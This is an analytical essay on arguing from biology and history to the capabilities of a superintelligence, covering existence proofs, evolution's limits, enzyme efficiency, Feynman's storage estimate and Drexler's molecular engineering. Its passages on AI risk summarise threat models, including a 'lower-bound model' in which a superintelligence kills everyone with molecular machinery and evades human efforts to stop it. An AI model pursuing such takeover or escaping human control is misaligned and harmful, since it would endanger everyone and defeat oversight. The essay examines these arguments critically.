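# Arguing from biology and history to what a superintelligence could do, and the danger of calling hard feats impossible

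## The argument from what already exists

The argument from what already exists is a way of estimating what a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could do before anyone has built one. People who use it point to something real, such as a bird or a living cell, and reason that a system better at design than whatever produced the example could match it. They treat the example as a minimum, since the system could perhaps do a good deal more. Critics accept the examples but reply that a thing can exist without anyone being able to make it to order.

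The two sides fear opposite mistakes, complacency about a superintelligence and credulity about its powers. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, describes a catastrophe in which someone builds a powerful machine and takes little care over what it does because they don't believe it is strong enough to hurt them. An online essay, *The Futility of Intelligence*, complains that people now use the word "intelligence" as they once used "magic", to explain anything at all, so the word rules nothing out. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) adds that belief in an unstoppable machine "could lead to hopelessness and inaction". The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) presents the dispute as an exchange in which sober people point out that nobody can do physically impossible things, however smart they are, and speculators answer that a chimp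 who felt safe up a tree could never have predicted ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. The chimp example is a good reason to distrust lists of impossible things, but it doesn't show which items on them are wrong.

### Terms

A *superintelligence* is a system that does much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word in 2014. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* notes that these tasks include writing novels and persuading people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, as well as calculus and chess. In objections listed by the magazine The New Atlantis, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that the idea is confused, because intelligence has many dimensions and so "smarter than humans" means nothing. His objection counts against picturing intelligence as a single scale from mice to machines,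 but it counts less against a definition that compares performance task by task.

An *existence proof* is an actual case that shows a kind of thing is possible, even if no one knows how to make it. In the stricter mathematical sense, it is a proof that some object exists, which likewise may not show how to find it.

A *lower bound* on ability is a level that ability is argued to reach or exceed. In Yudkowsky's example, a civil engineer who cannot calculate the exact weight a bridge will support may still be able to show that it supports at least 30 tons. A lower bound for one agent also holds for any stronger agent. An *upper bound* is a level that ability is argued never to exceed. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) looks for upper bounds by considering a system with arbitrarily large cognitive ability, memory and computing power that is still subject to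 physical law. Anything that system cannot do, a weaker one cannot do either.

A superintelligence's abilities must have some ceiling. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that some forecasting may be possible because the laws that constrain people will also constrain a superintelligence. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* points out that real progress can't go to infinity, as it does in simplified models of runaway AI progress. The disagreement is over *headroom*, the distance between the best performance seen so far and the best possible. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that there is a great deal of headroom, since physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times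 faster than human ones, never sleep, and copy themselves. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) grants that electronic machines probably face much looser physical limits than brains do, but argues that intelligence is a complex phenomenon and may have limits of its own that no one can derive from physics. The paper argues that there is no reason to think humans are close to such limits, but also little reason to think the limits are far above us.

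*Physical possibility* is what the laws of nature permit, regardless of who is acting or what resources they need. *Practical feasibility* is what a particular agent can do with given knowledge, tools, materials and time. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010), an essay on the limits of physics, makes much the same distinction between what the laws of nature forbid and what is "possible in theory, but impossible in practice". It counts the limits of the human brain among the practical obstacles, since nobody can carry out an experiment that nobody can think of. A better mind would therefore help most with feats that are out of reach only because nobody has had the right ideas. It is much less clear how far it would help with feats limited by materials or time.

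### The steps

Write X for the existing thing, and P for the process that made it. The argument runs:

1. X exists, so X is physically possible.
2. Process P produced X.
3. The system designs at least as well as P, in the respects that matter for making X.
4. So the system could produce X, given enough time and means.

Step 1 is deductive. Whatever is actual is possible, so the inference holds if the example is real. The argument can still go wrong if it describes the example too generously. A seagull shows that a body weighing about a kilogram can fly on muscle power, but not that a hundred-ton body can.

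Step 2 is a historical claim. For living things, P is natural selection, and few people in this debate dispute that. But in addition to mutation and survival, P had a planet and billions of years.

Most of the risk is in step 3, which compares two very different designers. Kelly's objection is useful here, because "at least as well" means little unless we specify in what respects. A system might far surpass natural selection at planning a molecule but fall short of it at running enormous numbers of trials. There are reasons to expect the comparison to favour the system. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the human brain as a very specific organ with tight constraints on cell count, energy, signalling speed and memory, and infers that systems free of those constraints could very likely learn and solve problems much better than people can. That supports the claim that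 a system could surpass humans, but leaves open whether it could match evolution at this particular task. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has a separate section on how evolutionary difficulty relates to engineering difficulty, and labels the larger inquiry an open problem.

A more radical doubt is that P may have some ingredient no engineer can copy. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) attributes such a view to the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, with intelligence as the X. On this view, if intelligence emerges only from biological evolution, something in the biology may make a non-biological version impossible. The paper also gives Bostrom's reply that a superintelligence might still come about through biological evolution or modification. That reply defends the possibility of superintelligence, but the inference from brains to computers still needs other support.

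Step 4 follows only on a strong reading of step 3. If "designs at least as well" means that the system can reach every design P could reach and can also get it built, the conclusion is automatic, but it still has to be shown that some system can do this. If it means only that the system is, in general, a cleverer designer, the conclusion doesn't follow, because somebody still has to turn the design into an object. The phrase "given enough time and means" is ambiguous in a similar way. The conclusion is hard to deny but of no practical interest if the system has a planet and a billion years, and alarming if it needs only one laboratory and a month. The alarming version needs evidence about what can be done in a laboratory in a month, which X cannot provide. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* raises this objection, arguing that however brilliant the system, the physical items it needs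 take time to make, and people may be able to frustrate its plans in the meantime.

Hardly anyone forms a view about AI by working through such a list. The philosopher David Chalmers asked for an explicit argument, with premises and a conclusion, for expecting artificial general intelligence to end in ruin. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* offered one, but conceded that people's actual reason is a probabilistic update on many lines of evidence. As one of those lines, an existence proof only has to make the conclusion more likely. How much more likely still depends on how good the comparison in step 3 is.

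### Birds and aeroplanes

Flight is the stock example, and the argument works especially well for it. Birds are heavier than air and they fly, so heavier-than-air flight is physically possible. That was enough, even in 1700, to refute anyone who claimed that the laws of nature forbid it. The next question is whether human engineers were at least as good as natural selection, which produced birds, in the respects that matter for flight. In 1700 they were not, because they had no light engine and no tested wing shapes. Two centuries later they had both and they flew, so flight, which had been possible all along, had become feasible.

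An aeroplane doesn't flap, feed itself or lay eggs, so if X had been "a bird", step 4 would still be unconfirmed. Engineers took one property of birds, flight, achieved it by other means, and then far surpassed what birds can do. According to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another part of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, aircraft carry cargo ten thousand times as heavy as the strongest birds can, at more than ten times the speed of the fastest. The bird therefore set a lower bound far below what was possible, but nobody could have inferred the figure of ten thousand from the bird. Exceeding the bound took aerodynamics and engines, and predicting by how much would have taken calculation.

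### One success against many failures

A single working example proves that something is possible, but it is impossible only if every way of doing it fails, including the ways nobody has thought of yet. Yudkowsky makes this point about flying machines, nuclear power and trips to the Moon. In that passage he was answering people who declared it impossible to build a reliably benevolent AI, so he was defending the hope of building one, not arguing that AI is dangerous.

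Repeated failures don't prove that a feat is impossible. A hundred crashed gliders rule out only those hundred gliders. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the many unworkable aircraft designs of the seventeenth century and earlier showed that working designs were hard to find among all the possible ones. Failures are still evidence. If able people have tried varied methods for a long time, it is reasonable to expect the next attempt to fail too, and it usually will. But that expectation is based on what those people can do with their tools, so it is no longer well supported when the tools change.

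Proofs of impossibility start from a law or a theorem. Relativity rules out accelerating past the speed of light. The classic example in computing is the halting problem, which no general method can solve because none can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. Rice's theorem, a related result from 1953, implies that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program performs multiplication. Yet chip makers sell chips that multiply reliably. Yudkowsky explains that they can do this because they choose designs they can understand and never face an arbitrary one. A proof of impossibility applies only to the exact task it describes, so a similar but easier task may still be possible.

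The asymmetry is easy to overstate, because many things that will never happen have not been proved impossible. The supplement is fairly careful about this. It accepts that sceptics are often right that a technology is further off than optimists believe, and claims only that they tend to be wrong when they say "never". It limits even that claim to concrete tasks in the world that the laws of physics are known to permit and that may be done by any method. For such tasks, it says, history suggests there is "often some way to succeed". An existence proof shows that physics permits the feat. But whether there is often a way to succeed is a question about the historical record, and a few famous inventions, picked by people who know how they turned out, can't settle it.

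### The argument in writing about AI

The oldest part of the argument dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines would eventually be able to raise their own intelligence and learn from each gain how to make the next, until human minds were far behind. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount his suggestion in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Good's idea gives a reason to expect a better designer than any so far, which is the sort of thing step 3 calls for, but it doesn't show that any particular feat is possible.

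Yudkowsky's 2006 draft was published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a volume on global catastrophes edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky begins its passage on bounding future powers with prophets in 1900 who try to list what human civilization could not do in a billion years. Later generations would have done some of those things before the century ended, including turning lead into gold. If ordinary human brains break the limits that earlier people set, limits set for a better kind of brain deserve even less trust. This is an argument against confident upper bounds, and it doesn't show that any particular feat is possible.

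The chapter then recommends assuming that an AI has absolute power, as a *conservative assumption*, which is one chosen to make a claim harder to establish so that the claim survives if the assumption is wrong. If a safety plan would hold even against an AI with magical abilities, its designer doesn't need to know what the AI can really do. This is sound advice for testing safety plans, but in a forecast of disaster the assumption isn't conservative, because it makes the conclusion easier to reach.

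Yudkowsky's 2022 list *AGI Ruin* makes the argument explicitly in terms of bounds. It says that human ability will not set an upper bound on AI, citing AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. It grants that theoretical upper bounds exist but judges them very high. It then describes a system that uses molecular-scale machinery to kill everyone, and calls this a "lower-bound model" because a real superintelligence could do at least this and might find something better. Showing that events would probably take another course doesn't answer this claim, but if critics showed that the machinery was out of reach in the time available, its defenders would need a different lower bound.

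In the same list, Yudkowsky writes that none of the problems of making AI safe is impossible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. But they have no such textbook, he argues, and must succeed on the first critical try. He therefore treats the gap between possible and feasible as deadly for people but barely relevant to a superintelligence. These judgements are consistent if a superintelligence would close that gap far faster than people do. That claim needs support, which pointing to an existing organism doesn't provide.

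The 2025 supplement calls nature "an existence proof" and living things a lower bound. It also warns that physical possibility doesn't prove engineers will succeed, and that early smarter-than-human systems might not get near the physical limits. The authors' "best guess" is that a superintelligence could build such machinery, because the problem seems to them mostly a matter of thinking, and testing need not take very long. They add that the book's case doesn't depend on this guess.

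## What living things show to be possible

People who argue from living things to the powers of a superintelligence usually begin with algae. Many algae are single cells a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that run on sunlight, take their materials from the water around them and make copies of themselves. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes them as solar-powered, self-replicating factories and says that a population can double in less than a day. At one doubling a day, a population grows about a thousandfold in ten days and a billionfold in thirty. No pond sustains that rate for long, because the cells shade one another and use up the nutrients. Algae show that a microscopic factory can gather its own energy and build a complete copy of itself within a day, although they build nothing except more algae.

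### Machines inside the cell

Algae can copy themselves because they contain ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in every living cell. To make a protein, the cell first copies a gene from its DNA into a strand of messenger RNA, a closely related molecule. A ribosome then moves along the strand three letters at a time. Each group of three letters stands for one of about twenty amino acids, small molecules that link end to end. Transfer RNA brings the matching amino acid, and the ribosome joins it to the growing chain, continuing until it reaches a group that means "stop". The finished chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does.

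The same ribosome makes different proteins from different messages. The supplement compares it to a universal 3D printer and notes that porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria all have essentially the same one. Genetic engineers rely on this when they put the human gene for insulin, a protein of only fifty-one amino acids, into bacteria and collect human insulin. So a programmable assembler can exist at the molecular scale, and people can already program one to some extent.

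Calling the ribosome "universal" overstates what it can do, though, because it makes only chains of amino acids. Organisms produce bone and wood indirectly, by making enzymes (proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions), which then produce the harder material or its ingredients. A more serious limit is that most possible sequences don't fold into anything useful. The ribosome will string together almost any sequence, but it doesn't help find the useful ones. The engineers who made insulin already had a sequence that worked, because natural selection had produced it.

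Other molecular machines do mechanical work. ATP synthase makes ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. Protons flow through it and turn a rotor, much as water turns a mill wheel, and the rotor drives the reaction that makes ATP. It has twenty-nine protein chains and more than 100,000 atoms. Kinesin, a much smaller machine, hauls cargo along fibres inside nerve cells. It has two "feet", and one grips the fibre while the other moves forward, up to 200 times a second. Both machines work even though heat makes every molecule in a cell jostle violently, which a sceptic might have expected to wreck any rotor or walker of this size. But they run in warm salty water, inside cells that supply them with fuel and replace them when they fail, so they are weak evidence about machines that would have to work in dry air.

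### Intelligence on about twenty watts

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible and can run on little power. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, put the brain at 2 per cent of the body's mass and about 20 per cent of its energy use. Someone who lives on 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 97 watts, and a fifth of that is about 20 watts. At that rate, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over twenty years of growing up and learning, roughly equal to the electricity a European household uses in a year.

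The human brain runs on far less than a megawatt, so physics doesn't require megawatts for human-level thinking. We can't infer from this how much power a computer would need, because its parts work differently from neurons. The brain's power use also leaves out what it took to find the design. A child's brain learns quickly from little energy partly because it starts with a genome that hundreds of millions of years of selection had already shaped, and nobody has a good way to include that selection in the energy total.

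### Feynman's calculation

In his December 1959 talk *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1960) asked how small a space could hold all the books in the world. He worked out a number by other means and then checked it against a biological example, which was a more careful use of biology than most.

He first estimated the amount of information. From the holdings of three great national libraries, he guessed that there were about 24 million volumes of interest, and he assumed that each was as long as a volume of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He counted six or seven bits per letter, a bit being a single choice between two symbols, and got a total of about 10^15 bits. This allows a generous 6 million or so letters per volume.

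Then he estimated the space. Each bit would be a tiny cube of one metal or another, 5 atoms along each edge, or 125 atoms in all, so that a few wandering atoms would not destroy it. He rounded this to 100 atoms a bit. All the books would then need

10^15 bits × 100 atoms = 10^17 atoms,

which is a cube about 460,000 atoms along each edge. Elsewhere in the talk Feynman reckons 32 atoms to 80 angstroms, or a quarter of a nanometre each, and at that spacing the cube is about 0.12 millimetres wide. His own figure was one two-hundredth of an inch, or 0.127 millimetres, about the smallest speck of dust the eye can see.

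Feynman checked his figure of 100 atoms a bit against DNA, which stores information in cells at about 50 atoms a bit. Since organisms already use half as many atoms as he had allowed, nobody could object that 100 were too few. But DNA doesn't show that the rest of his scheme would work, because molecular machines can read DNA by moving along the thread, whereas a solid block of metal has nearly all of its bits in the interior, where they are hard to reach. Feynman said that he was discussing only what the laws of physics allow, and that reading the block would take an electron microscope a hundred times better than any in existence. Theorems showed that the usual symmetrical lenses could do no better, so he asked why the lenses had to be symmetrical. Physicists later built correctors that drop the symmetry, and they can now see single atoms in thin samples, but they are still a long way from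 reading the middle of a block.

Engineers haven't yet reached Feynman's density. The supplement compares his cube with a 2-terabyte microSD card, which holds about 17.6 trillion bits, or one fifty-seventh of what he wanted to store. It gives the storage element inside the card as 0.6 millimetres per side, without a source, and concludes that engineers have come within three orders of magnitude of his estimate. If that element is a cube, the card stores bits about 6,000 times less densely than Feynman proposed, which is closer to four orders of magnitude. The whole card, with its casing, measures 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres and stores bits several million times less densely than he proposed. The true figure for the memory itself lies between these two.

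Other parts of the talk fared better. Feynman wanted computers with wires 10 or 100 atoms thick, and according to the supplement, transistor gates in the best commercial chips are now less than a hundred atoms across. He also pointed out that he could recognize a friend's face at a glance, while no computer of the day could even tell that a photograph showed a man. He attributed the difference to the brain's enormous number of microscopic parts and saw no physical law against making computer parts smaller still, and phones now recognize faces. His timing was less reliable. He imagined telling the librarian at Caltech, his university, that in ten years her 120,000 volumes would fit on one library card. By his own estimate that is about 5 trillion bits, roughly a third of what a 2-terabyte card can hold, but storage that small took more than half a century to arrive.

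### How natural selection gets stuck

Feynman used DNA as a lower bound on what is possible. How far engineers could exceed such bounds depends partly on how well natural selection designs things, and it works under restrictions that people don't share. Each change begins as a mutation, a copying error in an existing design, and usually spreads only if it immediately helps its bearers reproduce. A harmful change usually disappears, even if it would become useful after three more changes.

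A nerve in the giraffe's neck is the standard illustration. In fish, the corresponding nerve runs straight from the brain to the gills. In giraffes, it runs from the brain down the whole neck, loops around the large artery above the heart, and goes back up to the larynx, which it controls. It is about fifteen feet long, and by the supplement's estimate, signals take ten to twenty times longer than they need to. As necks grew longer over many generations, the nerve stretched. Rerouting it would take several genetic changes at once, none of them useful without the others.

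The vertebrate eye has a similar fault. Its nerves lie in front of the light-detecting cells and leave the eye through a hole, which causes a blind spot. Octopuses evolved eyes separately, and their nerves lie behind the light-detecting cells, so they have no blind spot. The eye is a less clear example than the giraffe, because some physiologists argue that the vertebrate layout is useful because it puts the light-detecting cells right beside the tissue that nourishes and renews them. An engineer could plausibly keep that advantage and remove the blind spot, but nobody has shown that the vertebrate layout is simply a mistake.

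Biologists call a design a local optimum if every small change makes it worse, even though some large change would make it better. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the human appendix as an example. It gets infected, and before surgery was available the infection often killed people, so people might have been better off without an appendix. But a smaller appendix gets infected more easily, so shrinking it gradually would make people worse off before it disappeared.

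Designs with many interdependent parts are hard for evolution to reach for the same reason. Suppose an adaptation needs five genes together, and each is present in 10 per cent of the population. Only one individual in 100,000 will have all five, and sexual reproduction will break up the set in the next generation. A gene that is hugely useful once in 100,000 cases has almost no chance of spreading. Selection builds complicated things through a series of additions, each of which is useful when it appears.

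The wheel seems to have evolved only three times, in ATP synthase and in two kinds of rotating tail on microbes. The supplement argues that wheels are hard for evolution to stumble upon because a wheel and its bearing are each useless without the other. That is part of the reason there are no wheeled animals. Wheels are also awkward for anything that grows from cells, because an animal's wheel would consist of living tissue, and its blood vessels would twist as it turned. The three known wheels avoid this problem because they are single molecular assemblies that need no blood.

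Selection can also improve only a limited amount at a time. It works through some individuals dying or failing to reproduce, and many of those losses only remove new harmful mutations. Meanwhile, other useful traits decay. According to the supplement, the standard account is that people lost many genes for smell this way while selection was favouring intelligence.

### How fast selection works

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky (2007) uses two formulas from population genetics to argue that selection is a slow and inefficient designer. Both concern a mutation whose carriers have, on average, 1 + s times as many offspring as everyone else. If s = 0.03, carriers have 3 per cent more offspring, which is a large advantage for a single mutation.

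Most new mutations die out, even useful ones. A new mutation starts in one individual, and in a population of constant size an average individual passes on only about one copy of a gene. If the number of copies varies at random around that average, the mutation has more than a one-in-three chance of vanishing in the first generation. Let p be the probability that it survives for good. It dies out only if the line of every copy dies out, which gives

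1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p).

When s is small, the solution is close to p = 2s, so a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading to the whole population. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version, 2s/ρ², where ρ² measures how much the number of offspring varies. The odds are therefore worse in species where a few parents have most of the young. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports simulations of 250,000 individuals, run 200,000 times for each value of s. The results were close to 2s for small advantages but departed from it for large ones, as they must, since a probability can't exceed 1.

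If the mutation does take hold, it needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N, where ln is the natural logarithm. While bearers are rare, their number grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation, so they take about ln(N)/s generations to become common. The non-bearers then dwindle at a similar rate, which takes about another ln(N)/s generations.

| Population (N) | Advantage (s) | Generations to spread |
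|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 768 |
| 500,000 | 0.03 | 875 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 921 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 2,763 |

The supplement gets one of these figures wrong. It gives 768 generations for a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 100,000, and 2,763 for the same advantage in a population of a million. The formula gives 921 for the larger population. The figure of 2,763 is correct for a 1 per cent advantage, which is how Yudkowsky used it in 2007, and the supplement seems to have repeated it with the wrong percentage. The error makes population size look far more important than it is, because a population ten times larger adds only a fifth to the time.

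The formula is approximate. *Sweeps in time* uses a variant, 2 ln(2Ns)/s, which gives about 580 generations, compared with 768 from the simpler one. Waiting for the mutation to become established can take longer than either. Yudkowsky estimates that in a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million letters of DNA, a particular mutation appears about once in a hundred generations. With a 6 per cent chance of becoming established each time, it has to appear about seventeen times on average, which takes some 1,700 generations.

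An adaptation with several parts takes longer still to evolve if each part depends on the one before. In Yudkowsky's example, gene B gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to individuals who also carry gene A. While 1 per cent of the population carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 per cent, and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. So A has to become common before B is likely to spread, and the same goes for B and the next gene, whereas a programmer can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

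How many years this takes depends on the organism. At 25 years a generation, 768 generations is about 19,000 years. For an alga that divides once a day, it is about two years, and even a population of a billion billion would need less than eight if the formula still holds at that size. Strong selection shortens the time further. *Sweepstakes reproductive success via pervasive and recurrent selective sweeps* estimates that useful mutations in Atlantic cod take around 20 generations, or a century, to spread through perhaps a billion fish. Early twentieth-century naturalists had doubted that selection was fast enough to matter much, as *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks* recounts, and mathematical models helped to remove the doubt. Slowness therefore explains a good deal about giraffes and people but very little about microbes,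 which have had billions of years of short generations in enormous populations. If microbes' molecular machines have obvious faults, the better design must have been out of selection's reach or offered little advantage.

### Would anything better have evolved already?

One objection is that cells have been competing for billions of years, so if a much better ribosome were possible, some cell would surely have it. The usual reply is that steel, transistors and lasers are physically possible and useful, yet no organism makes them. These examples show that not everything possible has evolved, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim about ribosomes. People make steel in furnaces and transistors in clean rooms, while a cell has to do its chemistry in water, at mild temperatures, without stopping to be rebuilt.

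Bostrom and colleagues turn the objection into a question about proposals to enhance the human body. If a change would be beneficial, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" One answer they accept is that conditions have changed. A bigger or busier brain needs more energy, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, but most people in rich countries now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections. Another is that selection couldn't produce the trait, or hasn't had time. It seems unlikely that any organism could make diamond teeth. The ability to digest milk in adulthood has been spreading for only 5,000 to 10,000 years, and about 35 per cent of the world's adults have it. A third is that people want something that never helped anyone to reproduce, such as contraception.

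If none of these answers fits, they advise suspecting a hidden drawback. One form of a gene called apolipoprotein E raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but also protects children against diarrhoea, so removing it has a drawback that is easy to overlook. They also warn that evolution has often done with primitive means what people can't do with their best technology, which applies well beyond medicine.

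The strength of biological materials is a good test because the answer depends on which property one measures. The supplement argues that flesh is weak because folded proteins are held in shape by relatively weak forces, which it likens to static cling. A bond between two carbon atoms in diamond has an energy of about half an attojoule, and the forces that fold proteins are at least ten times weaker. This weakness helps natural selection, because a small mutation in a loosely folded protein often yields something that still works, perhaps slightly better, whereas a change to a tightly bonded structure is more likely to yield nothing useful. In reply to the essay *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, Yudkowsky granted that proteins also contain strong bonds but argued that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joints. A protein engineer who commented on the essay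 considered the static-cling description factually false but still a good analogy.

So far this favours a large headroom, but only for strength, meaning resistance to a steady load. Toughness, the energy a material absorbs before it breaks, also matters, and ordinary diamond is brittle. Another participant in the discussion of that essay found toughness figures of about 2 for common natural diamond, 2 to 4 for bone (higher locally as cracks form), and up to 26.6 for one engineered form of diamond. A physicist in the same discussion thought that an ideal carbon composite would beat bone, tooth or spider silk by less than a factor of ten, and that spider silk is already close to the limit for the kind of bonds in its chains. These are forum comments, not measurements made for the purpose. If they are roughly right, a hundredfold difference in the strength of individual bonds gives less than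 a tenfold improvement in a usable material.

### How close organisms come to physical limits

Some traits leave almost no room for improvement. Rod cells in the retina, which people use to see in dim light, can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. (The eye as a whole is less sensitive than its rods, because many photons that enter it never trigger one.) ATP synthase can't store more energy in ATP than the flow of protons supplies, and it is already so efficient that no redesign could get much more ATP from the same flow. Even the supplement, which argues that engineers could do much better than biology, calls such molecular wheels "incredibly thermodynamically efficient".

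Enzymes are the best place to look for a general pattern, because biochemists have measured thousands of them against a known limit. An enzyme must meet a molecule before acting on it, and both drift through water at random, so there is a maximum rate at which they can meet. Biochemists compare enzymes with this diffusion limit using the ratio kcat/KM, which describes how fast an enzyme works when the molecules it acts on are scarce. The limit is between 10^8 and 10^10 litres per mole per second. Triosephosphate isomerase, an enzyme that helps to break down sugar, comes close to it and is a common textbook example.

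Most enzymes fall far below this limit. In 2011 Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues collected published values for several thousand enzymes in *The moderately efficient enzyme* and found that the average one has a ratio of about 10^5, at least a thousand times below the limit. It carries out about ten reactions a second when fully supplied, and BioNumbers' *Median kcat/KM number for the entire data set of enzymes* adds that about 60 per cent of enzymes carry out between 1 and 100. *Conserved interfaces mediate multiple protein–protein interactions in a prokaryotic metabolon*, drawing on the same data, gives a range of ratios from 10^2 to 10^9. Even the enzymes that work directly alongside triosephosphate isomerase are far less efficient.

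The likely reason is that a faster enzyme often doesn't help the organism. If another step limits how quickly a cell can use its food, a mutation that speeds up this enzyme gives the cell almost no advantage. *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts* offers this explanation as an assumption, and takes it as a reason to think that laboratories can improve on natural enzymes. In *Resource uptake and the evolution of moderately efficient enzymes*, Labourel and Rajon reach a similar result with a model in which cells compete for resources. In their model, selection for efficiency is strong only up to a point.

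Chance also limits how far selection can refine a trait. In a population of size N, a mutation with no effect still has a 1/N chance of spreading to every member. A mutation with a small advantage s has a chance of about 2s, and if that is no greater than 1/N, selection can't effectively favor it. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* describes this drift barrier for copying errors, which cells could reduce further but don't. In a population of 100,000, the threshold is an advantage of about 5 in a million. Selection can therefore make very fine improvements, and finer ones in larger populations, but the result may still fall short of the physical limit.

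Some enzymes may be slow because their particular reactions are hard to speed up. The diffusion limit applies to every enzyme, but that doesn't mean each one could reach it. So the thousandfold gap between the average enzyme and the limit overstates how much faster some enzymes could get, and we can't tell which ones from the average.

### Where to expect headroom

These cases suggest that a trait probably has a lot of room for improvement if something specific would have stopped selection from improving it further. The better design may need several changes at once or a material that cells can't make, or further improvement may have brought no more offspring. A trait probably has little room for improvement if it is ancient, small mutations can adjust it, and every small gain would have helped. If measurements show that a trait is already close to a physical limit, it has little room left,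 whatever its history.

The rule applies differently to different properties of the same machine. An engineer could probably design a machine that handles a wider range of materials than ribosomes do. Nearly every protein in a cell depends on the same genetic code, so a mutation that changed the code would alter thousands of proteins at once and usually kill the cell. Selection therefore seems unable to change the code easily, even if much better alternatives exist. There is probably less room to improve ribosomes' speed and accuracy, because small mutations can adjust both, and a bacterium that made proteins faster with no other disadvantage would outgrow its neighbours. There may also be a trade-off between the two.

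The brain is a promising place to look for headroom, at least in some respects. Scarce food and the width of the birth canal constrained its evolution, and neither constrains a machine with a power supply. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that there has been little specific selection for formal mathematics or literacy, which are recent demands. Pocket calculators support their point, since they outperform people at arithmetic. Headroom in judging other people's intentions is harder to assess. This skill has presumably mattered to human reproduction for a very long time, so the rule implies less headroom there, but no one knows of a physical limit to compare human ability with.

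The rule can't be used to estimate how large the headroom is, and it is easy to abuse, because an ingenious person can think of a reason why selection missed almost anything. Bostrom and colleagues offer a useful safeguard. If selection couldn't have used one method, they ask whether it could have got the same benefit by another. Organisms don't have titanium skeletons because they can't make the metal, but that doesn't explain why they lack some other, much stronger skeleton that they could have grown.

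### What organisms leave open

Even where there is plenty of room to improve on biology, an organism doesn't show that anyone could produce the same result on demand. Natural selection produced algae without a deadline or a set purpose, by keeping whatever happened to work, whereas a designer has to hit a target chosen in advance. In a 2007 essay on how poor a designer evolution is, Yudkowsky conceded that people couldn't build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. Biologists who want an organism to do something new still generally start with a living cell and change it. That works well for insulin, whose sequence already existed. Protein designers have also recently made working proteins that have no natural counterpart, so the ability to design on demand is real and growing, but the evidence for it comes from their laboratories rather than from the age or abundance of algae.

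Finding two traits in different organisms also doesn't show that one organism could have both. Some bacteria double in about twenty minutes, far faster than algae, but they live on rich food that other organisms have already made. An alga has to make its own food from light, water and carbon dioxide, and only so much light falls on a cell in twenty minutes. To find out whether a solar-powered cell could double that fast, someone would have to calculate how much energy a new cell takes to build and how much a cell that size can collect in the time.

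## Calculating what could be built beyond biology

Engineers can make such calculations even for machines that have no counterpart in nature. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler calls this *exploratory engineering*, which means working out from known physics what people could build before they have the tools to build it. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes one of his examples, the space rocket. In the early twentieth century, nobody had the metalworking skill to make a large aerospace vehicle. But engineers understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure fairly accurately. Those who studied the matter were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

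The sums are short. A rocket that starts with mass M and burns fuel until only mass m remains gains a speed of

v × ln(M/m),

where v is the speed of its exhaust. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, allowing for air and gravity, and a decent chemical fuel gives an exhaust speed of about 3. So M/m has to be about 23, which leaves 4.4 per cent of the starting mass for tanks, engines and cargo. If the tanks and engines alone take up 10 per cent, a single rocket can't reach orbit at all. With three stages, each of which drops away when empty, each stage has to add only a third of the speed, and 35 per cent of the mass is left after each burn. Subtract 10 per cent for the empty tanks and engines, and 25 per cent goes on to the next stage. After three stages the cargo is about 1.6 per cent of the starting mass.

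That is a lower bound, because builders who could make lighter tanks would do better, and later they did. Someone who had done the calculation still didn't know how to weld the tanks, pump the fuel or steer. As with aeroplanes, people cite rockets as an example because they worked.

### Drexler's method

In *Molecular engineering* (1981), Drexler argued that people able to design proteins could build machinery that positions reactive molecules with atomic precision. He worked this out at length in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which he revised into the book *Nanosystems* (1992). The book is about *mechanosynthesis*, in which a machine pushes reactive molecules into place so that they bond at chosen spots, whereas in ordinary chemistry they collide at random. Most of the parts he designed are *diamondoid*, meaning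 stiff, diamond-like structures made mainly of carbon.

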